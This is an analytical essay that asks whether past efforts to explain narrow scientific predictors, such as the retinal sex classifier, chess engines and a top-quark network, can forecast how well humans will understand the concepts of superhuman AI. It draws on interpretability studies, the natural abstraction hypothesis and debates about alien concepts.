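# Narrow Scientific Predictors as a Guide to Whether Humans Can Understand Superhuman AI Concepts

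## What the comparison is and what it is meant to predict

A narrow scientific predictor is a model trained to predict one kind of scientific or medical quantity, such as a diagnosis from an image. Over the past decade, researchers have built predictors that succeed where human experts fail, using cues that nobody could name, and have then tried to identify those cues. Some people now treat those attempts as evidence about general systems, meaning AI systems trained on broad data that can take on open-ended tasks in many fields. They reason that if scientists could find out what an opaque predictor had learned, people may also come to understand the concepts of general systems that surpass them. Others think the comparison makes this seem easier or harder than it will be, or that it supports no forecast at all.

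### The retinal sex classifier

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina's blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and the macula, whose small central pit, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists read these photographs for signs of disease, but they could not tell from one whether the patient was a man or a woman.

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes a network that can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. The Google team mainly wanted to predict heart risk, and the network also learned to predict age, smoking and blood pressure. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients, most of them from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and the rest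 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On new patients from both sources, the network reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 for sex. This means that if one man's photograph and one woman's are picked at random, there is a 97% chance that the network gives the man's the higher "male" score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Other teams have also predicted sex from retinal photographs, with lower scores on less tidy images. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 percent on UK Biobank images, and an accuracy of 78.6 percent on images from a London eye hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population.

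Poplin and colleagues made the first attempt to find the cue. They produced attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the prediction, and had ophthalmologists review 100 images without knowing which prediction the maps belonged to. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. This gives a location but little else, and only for the smaller, weaker models the team used to make the maps, not for the original network. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues complained in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that Google did not share the original. Later teams either trained a new network on the same task and tried to explain it, or looked for differences in their own measurements of men's and women's retinas without using a network.

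Dieck and colleagues collected ophthalmologists' guesses about how the network told men from women, which ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve head to, half in jest, traces of mascara. One guess involved the X chromosome. Most women have two and switch one off at random in each cell, which might leave a mosaic in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X and so no mosaic, yet the network classed 33 of 36 of them as female, and the team dropped the idea. To test size and distance, the team drew boxes by hand around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the measurements for men and women largely overlapped. Covering small patches of each photograph with a grey square and watching the network's score change worked better. The area around the disc mattered in 80 percent of 120 photographs. The team then examined that area in hundreds of images that the network had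 classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angle between the vessels leaving the disc differed between the sexes.

They then taught this cue in an online quiz, with a tutorial and 50 practice images. The 210 people who finished averaged 54 percent on the test images. The best scored around 70 percent, and the network scored 82.9 percent.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), using pictures of a network's workings only to generate hypotheses. For instance, when they altered photographs to raise the network's "male" score, extra vessel-like tubes appeared. They drew 14 specific hypotheses from such observations and tested each on 100 new photographs, where nine showed a difference between the sexes. Five of the nine held up on another 400 photographs. Male eyes had greater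 total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker ring around the optic disc. All five differences are small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. In the first batch, men also had quite clearly larger discs, but this difference almost disappeared in the second.

They then trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs to pick the man's photograph from a pair, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's. Both groups began at chance. After about 15 minutes of explanation and practice, the ophthalmologists reached 65.9 percent accuracy and the others 66.2 percent, so the ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage.

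The share of such pairs that a person gets right is the same quantity as an AUC, so the studies can be roughly compared. Trained people scored 0.66. The network of Delavari and colleagues scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, and the Google network scored 0.97. Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants may have learned everything their network could teach them. That is possible, but the network was trained on 3,306 photographs, against nearly 1.8 million for the Google network, and any cue that takes a large training set to learn would be missing from both the small network and the lesson.

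Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, found yet another candidate. They trained an image generator together with a classifier, searched for the single adjustments to a photograph that most changed the classifier's output, and showed experts the same eye with each adjustment turned up and down. For sex, the adjustment was the visibility of vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. More visible vessels meant a more "male" score. Earlier research had suggested the reverse, and the experts suspected a quirk of the dataset, such as how short sight or pigmentation happened to vary between its men and women. (The mascara joke turned out not to be so far off: a classifier for low haemoglobin, which worked from photographs of the outer eye, responded to eyeliner.)

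*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, March 2026) still describes the features that let networks predict sex from fundus images as elusive. Its own method combines 42 human-defined measurements of vessel angles, disc shape and colour, and identifies sex correctly in 80.4 percent of people over 40. This is closer to the networks' performance than the often-cited 0.97 suggests, because that figure is an AUC, not an accuracy. A network with an AUC of 0.93 was right 86.5 percent of the time. The populations differ, so the six-point gap is only a loose estimate of how much of the network's accuracy depends on features that no one has yet identified.

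### Features, concepts and anchors

A concept here is a distinction that a model or a person draws and uses, whether or not there is a word for it. Whatever the Google network uses to tell men's retinas from women's is one or more concepts. A feature is a pattern inside a model that responds to some property of the input and can be located and measured by researchers. The retinal studies never linked the concept to a feature of the Google network. They used maps, covered patches and altered images, all from other networks.

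They did have anchors, which are existing human terms, measurements or theories to which people can tie a model's concept. The term "optic disc" is one, and so is the angle between two vessels. Without anchors, Dieck and colleagues would have had a bright patch on a map and nothing to put in a tutorial. Translation means stating or teaching a model's concept so that people can apply it correctly to new cases. Dieck and colleagues attempted this with their tutorial, without much success.

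### Four grades of legibility

Legibility is the degree to which people can grasp a model's concept. When somebody reports that scientists have "explained" a model, the word may cover any of four achievements:

1. Locating: people can point to where the concept sits, in the input or inside the model.
2. Describing: people can put into words what the concept picks out.
3. Predicting: people can tell, for a new input, whether the concept applies according to the model.
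4. Using: people perform a task better because they have learned the concept.

Locating the signal is the least demanding task, but even here the retinal studies point to different parts of the eye. Korot and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 85.4 percent in eyes with a healthy fovea to 69.4 percent in eyes with foveal disease, which suggests that the fovea matters. Attention maps and tests with grey squares pointed more to the disc, and the work of Delavari and colleagues pointed mostly to the vessels. Together, the studies have pointed to most of what a fundus photograph shows. Korot and colleagues' network was also right on 77 percent of 714 photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade.

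Lang and colleagues separate the "where" of a cue from the "what", which is roughly the step from locating it to describing it. For some of their altered images, experts could see the change but could not say what it was. Lang and colleagues also add a "why", the biological or social cause that connects the cue to the outcome. None of the four grades requires knowing this cause. People can learn that male eyes have longer vessels, and use that fact, without knowing the reason for it.

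*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for prediction. It defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input or input-output pair, depends on some function of the machine. The concept may be familiar, such as "the machine refuses to answer", or foreign, such as "neuron 1383 fires". The model's own value for the concept is c = f(x, y), where x is the input, y is the model's output and f is the function. A person studies the concept, sees a new x (and perhaps y), and guesses a value ĉ. The score is how often ĉ matches c.

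A person's answers are therefore judged against the model's, including its mistakes. To pass this test on the retinal network, a person would have to answer "male" for women the network misclassifies as men. Delavari and colleagues instead scored participants against the patients' actual sex, so a person could do well using a cue the network never relied on. Dieck and colleagues came closer to the test of Kim and colleagues when they compared how confidently people and the network classified images correctly, but they found no significant correlation. Perhaps the participants had learned a cue the network relies on little, though with scores so close to chance, a weak correlation would be hard to detect.

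When nobody can query the model for its own value, Kim and colleagues use results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises after the lessons. This is the grade of using, and Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, set a demanding version of it in 1988. He called machine learning "weak" if a program only predicts better as it gets more data, and "strong" if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. "Ultra-strong" learning requires the program to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then outperform someone who has studied only the same data.

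Delavari and colleagues gave everyone both a presentation of the findings and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Without a group that only practised, there is no comparison with unaided study, so it remains unclear how much of the rise from 52 to 66 percent came from the explanation. Michie also wanted the program to do the teaching, but here the researchers had to work out the lesson themselves.

### The inference

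A reference class is the set of past cases whose success rate serves to forecast a new case. An insurer who knows nothing about a particular 20-year-old driver sets the premium from the accident record of other drivers of that age. In the comparison at issue, the new case is a general system that surpasses people, and the past cases are the narrow scientific predictors that scientists have tried to explain. Written out, the inference runs:

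1. Scientists have explained a certain share of opaque scientific predictors.
2. General superhuman systems are similar to those predictors in the relevant respects.
3. So people will explain a similar share of the concepts of general superhuman systems.

The count in the first premise depends on how each case is graded. Measured by use, trained people covered about a third of the distance between guessing and the Google network's 0.97. The case counts as a success if one relies on Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an account of the Delavari study from the institute behind it, but remains open if one relies on Yamashita and colleagues. The premise also counts predictors while the conclusion counts concepts, and a single yes-or-no question about the retina has produced half a dozen candidate cues. Deciding which predictors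 belong in the count is a further problem.

Doubts about the second premise can affect a forecast in two ways. Suppose scientists had explained six predictors in ten. Someone who thinks predictors are not much like general systems will discount the past cases, giving them less weight and moving back towards whatever they believed before. They can do this without knowing whether the differences make explanation easier or harder. Someone who has a reason to think a known difference does one or the other will shift the forecast above or below six in ten.

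Four differences raise such doubts. The first is the narrow target. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally give a predictive model its problem, its training data, a fixed input and output format, and an outside measure of success. In the retinal case, a recorded "male" or "female" gave the correct answer for every image, but many concepts of a general system may come with no such label. The second is existing vocabulary. Ophthalmology had names for the disc, the fovea and the vessels long before anyone trained a network on retinal images. The third is that the predictors had motivated explainers. Several teams spent years on the retinal puzzle even though, as Korot and colleagues stress, predicting sex from a retina has no clinical use in itself. A general system may have far more concepts than there are teams to study them. The fourth is language.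 The retinal network returned a score, and nobody could ask it what the score was based on. People can ask a general system that question and get an answer in words, though the answer may not be accurate.

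## The case that the scientific record makes translation look too easy

Three of these four differences helped the people who tried to explain the retinal network: the target was narrow, the vocabulary already existed, and the researchers were motivated. A general system's concepts may come with none of these advantages. Anyone who accepts this argument will give the past cases less weight and also lower their forecast that humans can understand such concepts.

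The narrow target probably helped most. Whatever the Google network used to predict sex must differ between men's and women's photographs. Researchers therefore had part of the explanation before they looked at an attention map, because they knew the cue indicated sex. The patients' recorded sex also let them test a proposed cue on new photographs without going back to the network, which is how Delavari and colleagues eliminated nine of their 14 hypotheses.

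Suppose instead that a general system draws some distinction partway through its work and uses it in contract law, chemistry and holiday planning. There is no outside record, such as a hospital's, to check the distinction against. Researchers could still measure when it is active and give people the prediction test of Kim and colleagues. But they would have to think of a candidate explanation without knowing what the distinction was for.

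After the retinal lessons, people still performed far worse than the Google network, despite a named target, a rich anatomical vocabulary and years of work by several teams. People learning from a general system with less of all three should expect to do worse still. But the fourth difference, that people can ask a general system questions, might offset some of this disadvantage.

### Results in unfamiliar terms

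*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) describes a further difficulty that the retinal case did not raise. Carter, a computational biologist, worries less about the inner workings of AI systems than about their outputs. The retinal network produced a score for "male", which everybody understood, and only how it computed that score was obscure. An AI system that does science may produce a theory whose terms mean nothing to the scientists who receive it. Carter's "legibility problem" is the risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding.

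Carter uses chess as a precedent. Engines are unquestionably better than human players, so players now trust them even though they often cannot follow the engines' moves. But no engine can change the rules of chess, whereas a more powerful scientific intelligence could change the core concepts that people use to describe the world. Carter draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that sciences occasionally go through revolutions in their basic concepts. Germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics each required scientists to think in a new framework, and the change took generations. Carter suggests that AI systems could bring about such changes in years or months.

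The historical examples also fit a more hopeful reading, since people did learn all three frameworks, and schools now teach germ theory to children. But people invented all three, which guaranteed that a human mind could understand them, and there is no such guarantee for a framework that an AI system invents.

Carter's point about speed holds either way. Suppose a field can absorb one new framework every ten years, and AI systems produce one a year. After 20 years, people would have learned two of the 20, even if they could have learned any one of them. We can only guess how fast AI systems will produce new frameworks. Carter points to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some of the agents stopped using English, but grants that it has little to do with science.

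Carter also proposes building AI systems to explain discoveries, as a "translation layer" between human and AI science, which suggests that Carter thinks translation is possible. The main risk Carter sees is that discoveries will be buried in more AI output than any human institution can sort through or put to use. But using a discovery does not always require fully understanding it. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, which has been in use for over 70 years, although scientists still do not fully know how it works.

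### Chess and the perfect move without a reason

Some of the best-known evidence against this view also comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that its network still picked up a broad range of human chess concepts. The researchers used probes, which are simple models used to predict the value of a concept, such as king safety, from a network's internal activity. One probe accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

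Some readers of the study found this unsurprising. People developed chess from earlier human games, adjusted its rules and then studied it for some 500 years. The best grandmasters still choose AlphaZero's move a fair share of the time, so some overlap between the network's concepts and those in chess books is to be expected. Nobody designed proteins or the weather for people to understand, so there is less reason to expect the same overlap in networks that predict them.

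Chess was also easy to probe. Existing code could calculate king safety and many other concepts for any position, so the researchers could label as many positions as they liked. Even so, the probes were rarely perfect, and some concepts became harder to read in the later layers of the network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The accuracy of reading human concepts fell from up to 85 percent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack. They may also hold the familiar concepts in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or the network may no longer use them by that point.

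A more radical argument starts from endgame tablebases, which are databases that give the perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds one backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position in which a player can give mate at once, then every position in which the opponent cannot prevent that, and so on until it has traced each won position to its mate. The tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions, and the longest win in them takes 549 moves. The writer Tim Krabbé said of some similar wins found earlier that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

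People can describe many chess tablebase moves in ordinary terms, such as exposing the enemy king. Others fit no such description. A single quiet step by the king, for example, can win because 20 moves later the king will land on exactly the right square. The full justification is the tree of variations that the program worked through, and there may be no shorter one. The database has no hidden concept here for people to grasp, so if superhuman performance tends towards this, translation will fail.

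People have still learned a good deal from tablebases. Two analysts argued in 1851 that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops, but tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on tablebase analysis.

Unlike a tablebase, a trained network has to compress what it learns. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To cover the seven-piece endings, it would have to handle about 1.6 million positions per parameter. It could not store the answers one by one, so it would need regularities that hold across many positions. Such regularities are concepts, so there would be something to translate.

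In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) measured how far such regularities go by testing Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on all non-trivial endings with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. In the 4.7 million positions with a king and one pawn on each side, an early version of the network made mistakes in about 10 percent without any search, and a strong version in 0.4 percent. When the strong version searched ahead, with 400 simulations per move, it made 423 mistakes, or one in about 11,000 positions.

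In these small endings, a network can learn patterns that capture nearly all of perfect play, and search handles most of the rest. The network made more mistakes at distances from mate where there were few positions, as one would expect if it learns recurring patterns. In one position, its initial output favored a king move that only draws and did not single out the winning move that the program settled on after about 12,000 simulations.

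The tablebase argument therefore applies less to what a system's network has learned than to answers the system reaches by long search. The distinction is not sharp, because Leela's network also does some looking ahead. What a network has learned may also be hard for people to follow, even though it is compressed, because one pattern can cover a million positions and still have ten thousand conditions.

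### What is left after the simple cues

In physics, Schwartz's *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) makes this leftover central to the case. A top quark is an unstable particle that physicists recognise by its decay products. The traditional method looks for particular signs among them, such as evidence of a W boson. A network trained on simulated collisions, with no physics built in, does significantly better.

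Physicists have tried to find out why, such as by fitting formulas to the network's output. According to Schwartz, they hope that the right combination of a few understandable quantities would match the network. He replies that the network always outperforms whatever simple quantities people extract from it, that this margin is the source of its power, and that the margin will grow. He also suggests that there may be concepts more powerful than symmetry, one of the most useful ideas in physics, that machines could appreciate but people never will.

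The first part of this argument is a problem for anyone who counts explained predictors. The top-quark network predicted a named target in a mature science, and motivated experts worked on explaining it, but the explanation still didn't fully account for the network's performance. The retinal case has a similar gap.

The prediction that the gap will grow has much weaker support. Schwartz argues for it by comparing the growth of language models with the slow evolution of brains, but a model's size is a poor guide to how much of it people can explain. A performance gap also doesn't show that the network has a deep concept that physicists lack, because the gap could come from hundreds of small corrections, each dull and easy to state.

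### Looking where the labels are

If models use concepts that people lack, we might expect researchers to have found many of them by now. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why they have not. They divide the distinctions that a model represents and uses (M) into those that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them (H) and the rest (X), which they call "xeno-representations".

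Most methods for studying models start from a human concept, so they mainly sample H. A probe needs labelled examples. Other methods contrast two sets of inputs that researchers have sorted by some property, or compare parts of a network with a fixed list of visual concepts. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, without needing labels. But researchers commonly judge such tools by whether people can sensibly label the features, which again favours familiar concepts.

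Suppose a model uses 1,000 distinctions and researchers look for 100 familiar ones. They find 90 and report a success rate of 90 percent, the same figure they would have reported if the model had used 10,000 distinctions.

If methods favour concepts that people can already name, named concepts will make up a larger share of those found than of those in the model as a whole. Unlike a general doubt about whether the cases are similar, this bias supports a lower estimate of how easily concepts translate. Nobody knows how much lower, because the argument gives no estimate of X, which could be most of M or almost nothing.

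The bias affects the retinal studies to different degrees. Yamashita and colleagues combined measurements that could only reveal familiar anatomy. Lang and colleagues started from the model instead, and found some changes that their experts could see but not name. A member of X might look like this at first, but so would an ordinary concept that experts needed more time to identify.

To tell the difference, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for a structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and that they keep failing to describe stably in human terms. Their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. The phrase "an upset expectation" roughly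 covers all four, but the feature might follow a more exact pattern. Kim and colleagues' test would measure what the phrase misses by the errors people make when they rely on it.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions among a model's internal states than people have descriptions. Let z = (z₁, …, zₘ) be the list of a network's activations at one point in its computation, and let Z be the set of all states it could be in. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so every subset of Z defines a property, and the set of all properties is the power set of Z.

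A description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings fit in a single numbered list. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem shows that its power set is too large for any such list, so some properties have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. With N possible states there are 2^N properties. A person could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it, but most of the lists would be hopelessly long. Even a tiny system has far more properties than there are short texts to describe them. Twenty units that can each be on or off have about a million joint states, and the number of properties of those states has more than 315,000 digits. The number of different 1,000-character texts written with 100 symbols has about 2,000 digits.

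This is correct, but it settles very little. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of 20 light switches, and nobody thinks the panel contains ideas beyond human reach. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary groupings of states that follow no pattern and have no function. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They count something as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation, and they treat which representations trained models contain as an empirical question.

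Another, more direct reply is that a trained network's code and parameters are a finite description of everything it computes, so the distinctions it uses are never among the properties that have no description. But people need a description short enough to learn, and counting subsets cannot show whether one exists.

### Missing words and unlearnable concepts

The main objection to this view is that people can acquire new concepts. Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865. If an engineer in 1800 had a network that predicted the efficiency of steam engines, and one of its features tracked entropy, the engineer would have no word or concept for that feature, so it would belong to X. Engineering students now learn the concept in a few weeks. They can do so because entropy is defined in terms of heat and temperature, which people could already measure. In a reversible process, the change in a body's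 entropy is the heat it receives divided by its temperature.

The definition of H leaves unclear whether a concept counts as available if people could learn it but haven't yet. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish concepts from words, noting that Russian has two basic words for the colors English calls "blue". They say people could completely describe one of their imagined xeno-representations, the "echoid", which makes distant words in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. They also reject the idea that unfamiliar representations must stay unknowable, and expect researchers to progress from locating them to partly translating them and sometimes to fully understanding them. Some evidence for this comes from chess, where four top grandmasters got better at solving positions after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero.

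The lack of a word for a concept is a reason to expect people to take longer to understand it. To support a forecast that they will never understand it, one would need examples of concepts that people could not learn even from a good teacher.

Unfamiliar senses are unlikely to provide many concepts that humans can't understand. An electronic nose registers chemicals as a changing pattern across an array of gas sensors. People can't smell this pattern, but they can plot it on a screen and study it.

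Length is a more serious obstacle. If a concept consists of several hundred weak cues, each with its own weight, a person could read and agree with the full description yet be unable to apply it to a new case. Of the four grades, the concept would meet describing but not using. The top-quark network may have learned a concept like this, and one may also explain why the Google network outperforms people trained on a few small differences in blood vessels. Writing, diagrams and computers help, but at some point the person is only carrying out the model's calculations.

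Some concepts may be beyond human minds. Schwartz compares teaching people what machines know to teaching calculus to a cat. But a cat has no notation, and Schwartz stresses how much notation helps physicists by letting them break a problem into blocks that they can master separately. The comparison would hold for concepts that do not break into blocks. Nobody has identified such a concept in a trained model, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise one, since it would look the same as a concept that nobody has learned yet.

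## The case that the scientific record makes translation look too hard

People may fail to learn a network's cue because it is a poor one, rather than because it is too advanced for them. A network that only has to classify retinal photographs as male or female can use any pattern that separates them, and it can combine hundreds of patterns. The result may have no good description because it is not a good way to divide up retinas. A general system has to use the same concepts in many tasks, which might push it towards concepts that people would recognise. If so, the retinal results make translation look harder than it would be for a general system.

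### Narrow tasks and poor concepts

An early version of this argument appears in the comments on Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020). Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they improved, because they would start to use the same concepts as people. He thought sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find better concepts that are alien to people, but guessed that a system ten times as intelligent as a person would still use mostly understandable ones. He also guessed that people could hand the problem of overseeing much stronger systems to such systems.

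Image classifiers looked like evidence against the idea that concepts come from the world rather than the viewer. Donald Hobson pointed out in the comments that networks had roughly matched people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the idea were right, he argued, networks and people should fail on the same pictures, but mostly they did not. He allowed that some of the mistakes made sense, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion.

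Shah replied that the same networks were far worse than people at other tasks involving images. People can interpret the networks' simplest features, which respond to edges, curves and colours. Only the high-level concepts are strange, and Shah argued that these are bad concepts that work on ImageNet because it is so narrow.

To see why a narrow task would allow this, suppose that 1,000 different patterns could each pick out the trees in a set of photographs. One might be "green above and brown below". Now the system must also recognise trees in winter, predict what lightning does to them and follow a sentence about planting one. If each new task rules out half of the remaining patterns, ten tasks leave about one. A network with a single task stops at the beginning, where training has no reason to prefer the pattern that people use to the other 999. (The Google network did learn several tasks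 at once, but each was a single answer about the same kind of photograph.)

Anyone who accepts this has a reason to raise their forecast. But the calculation shows only that broad tasks favour useful concepts. The human pattern is the last one left only if it is the most useful of the 1,000.

### Trees and betrayal

Hobson also defended a more general objection, that Shah seemed to place all concepts on a single line from worse than human to better. On such a line, a system would have to pass through human concepts to reach better ones. But specifying a concept takes a lot of information, so the space of possible concepts probably has many dimensions, and a system could reach better concepts without passing through human ones. At human level, its concepts would be about as useful for prediction as ours, but could still be different. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026)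 makes a related argument about abilities, that AI systems will probably be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

Another commenter answered that people have the concept "tree" because trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, not because of some peculiarity of the human mind, and that aliens who paid attention would notice that pattern too. The commenter thought they would also notice the patterns in human behaviour that people call anger and sadness, even if their minds were quite unlike ours. Shah agreed.

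Richard Ngo, another participant, accepted the point about trees but not about all concepts. He wrote that "betrayal" depends on how human minds work, and that those minds depend in turn on other people's concepts. He thought a system might well share people's low-level concepts without special effort by its designers, but was much less likely to share high-level ones, which include most of what people value. Shah replied that early AI systems will have to deal with people, which makes "betrayal" hard to avoid too. A system that never dealt with people might lack the concept, just as one that never dealt with Earth might lack "tree".

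On this account, whether a system learns human concepts depends on the range of things it has to predict. The retinal network never had to predict anything about surgery, blood flow or aging, so most of an ophthalmologist's concepts were of little use for its task.

Hobson also replied that if there were patterns as tight and useful as "tree" that people could not conceive of, nobody would know. Even entropy and inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives) went unnoticed for most of history. He added that one could construct a concept that is as good as a human one but different by taking a better, alien concept and spoiling it slightly. A spoiled version of "bird", for instance, might leave out ostriches and include the platypus.

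Shah answered that people have probably missed the better concepts because they lacked data, computing power or something similar, and that a human-level system would lack the same things. That answer is reasonable for systems near human level, but it doesn't help with the systems at issue here, which are well above that level.

The two sides identified something they could measure, which is how the classifiers' concepts compare with small children's. Hobson suggested that if the classifiers' concepts are simply bad, small children should have similarly bad ones. If the classifiers' concepts differ from children's without being uniformly worse, there are probably several workable sets of concepts at the same level of ability. He offered no data on children, but researchers have since measured how closely different models' concepts agree with each other and with people's.

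### Natural latents

The remark about aliens and trees is an informal statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. The hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will converge on much the same concepts, because those concepts reflect structure in the world. In a set of lecture slides, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away". For example, you can predict a good deal about the gas in one corner of a container from the temperature in the opposite corner, but almost nothing from the exact position of each molecule there. A system that has to make that prediction and can't keep track of everything will tend to keep the temperature and drop the rest.

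Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe there, but each explains it with a different hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. She can be sure if hers meets two conditions:

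- Mediation: the latent accounts for the whole dependence between the parts, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both is a natural latent. One example is the unknown bias of a coin that is flipped 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂), where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If the first batch contains 700 heads, you would expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But if you already knew that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the first batch would not help you predict the second. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. It is also very nearly redundant, because either batch is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03.

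Other summaries of the flips fail one condition or the other. The side that came up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, so this summary is close to redundant. But it does not mediate, because someone who knows only that heads led can still learn from 900 heads in the first batch to expect about 900 in the second. The full list of results from the first batch trivially mediates, because anyone who has it can learn nothing more from that batch. But it is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

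Suppose Bob has never thought about bias and explains the flips by the coin's shape and weight. If his explanation makes the two batches independent, it must contain all the information they share. Each batch reveals the bias, so Bob's description of the coin must be enough to work out the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the raw list from either batch as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each list on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

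The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side led in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose probability of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. Anyone who knows a latent that makes the batches independent, such as the coin's bias, therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side led.

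### What the theorem guarantees

If human concepts such as temperature are natural latents, a superhuman system that explains the same phenomena must be able to work them out. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar account of how scientific concepts survive changes of theory. General relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the right conditions, and a scientist who works with natural latents has some assurance that later theories will preserve them. A superhuman theory of gases would then still contain temperature, which would give people a familiar concept from which to start understanding it.

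But to understand the system's new concepts, people need the guarantee in the other direction. That would require the system's concept to be a natural latent and people's own concepts to already explain the dependence between the two parts. People and the system must also make the same predictions. The ophthalmologists and the retinal network did not, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the network's cue. It will also guarantee nothing about many superhuman concepts, because a concept that improves the system's predictions makes them differ from people's.

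A guarantee that one latent is a function of another also doesn't limit how complicated the function is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

People who argue that minds converge on the same concepts point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before hearing the word. They also cite research suggesting that neural networks converge on common representations. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems converge almost entirely because they are alike, rather than because the world is already divided into categories. The evidence from babies can't settle this, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them. Agreement between very different systems would be better evidence.

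The hypothesis is probably truer of some concepts than of others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that concepts of things people can see, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become alien as systems improve, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are different. People have kept the ancient Greeks' idea of a dog but replaced most of their ideas about fundamental physics. People also invent some concepts for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would need without the game. A superhuman scientific system would be most useful for its new theoretical and specialised concepts, where the case for convergence is weakest.

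### Learning from human writing

The argument from language does not depend on the world having natural divisions. Even if "tree" were an arbitrary human invention, a system trained to predict human writing would need to learn the concept, because people apply it whenever they choose the word. Hobson, who otherwise expected AI concepts to be alien, granted that a system trained on text might share human concepts for this reason.

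The retinal network was not trained on text, so researchers had to make every connection between its behaviour and the anatomy of the eye. A general system trained on text would already have learned the anatomy, and something about what its readers know. It could describe a retinal cue, identify which photographs its students get wrong and choose better examples. People could check the result with Kim and colleagues' prediction test, without having to trust the system's account of itself. Researchers have begun to test whether models can give such accounts.

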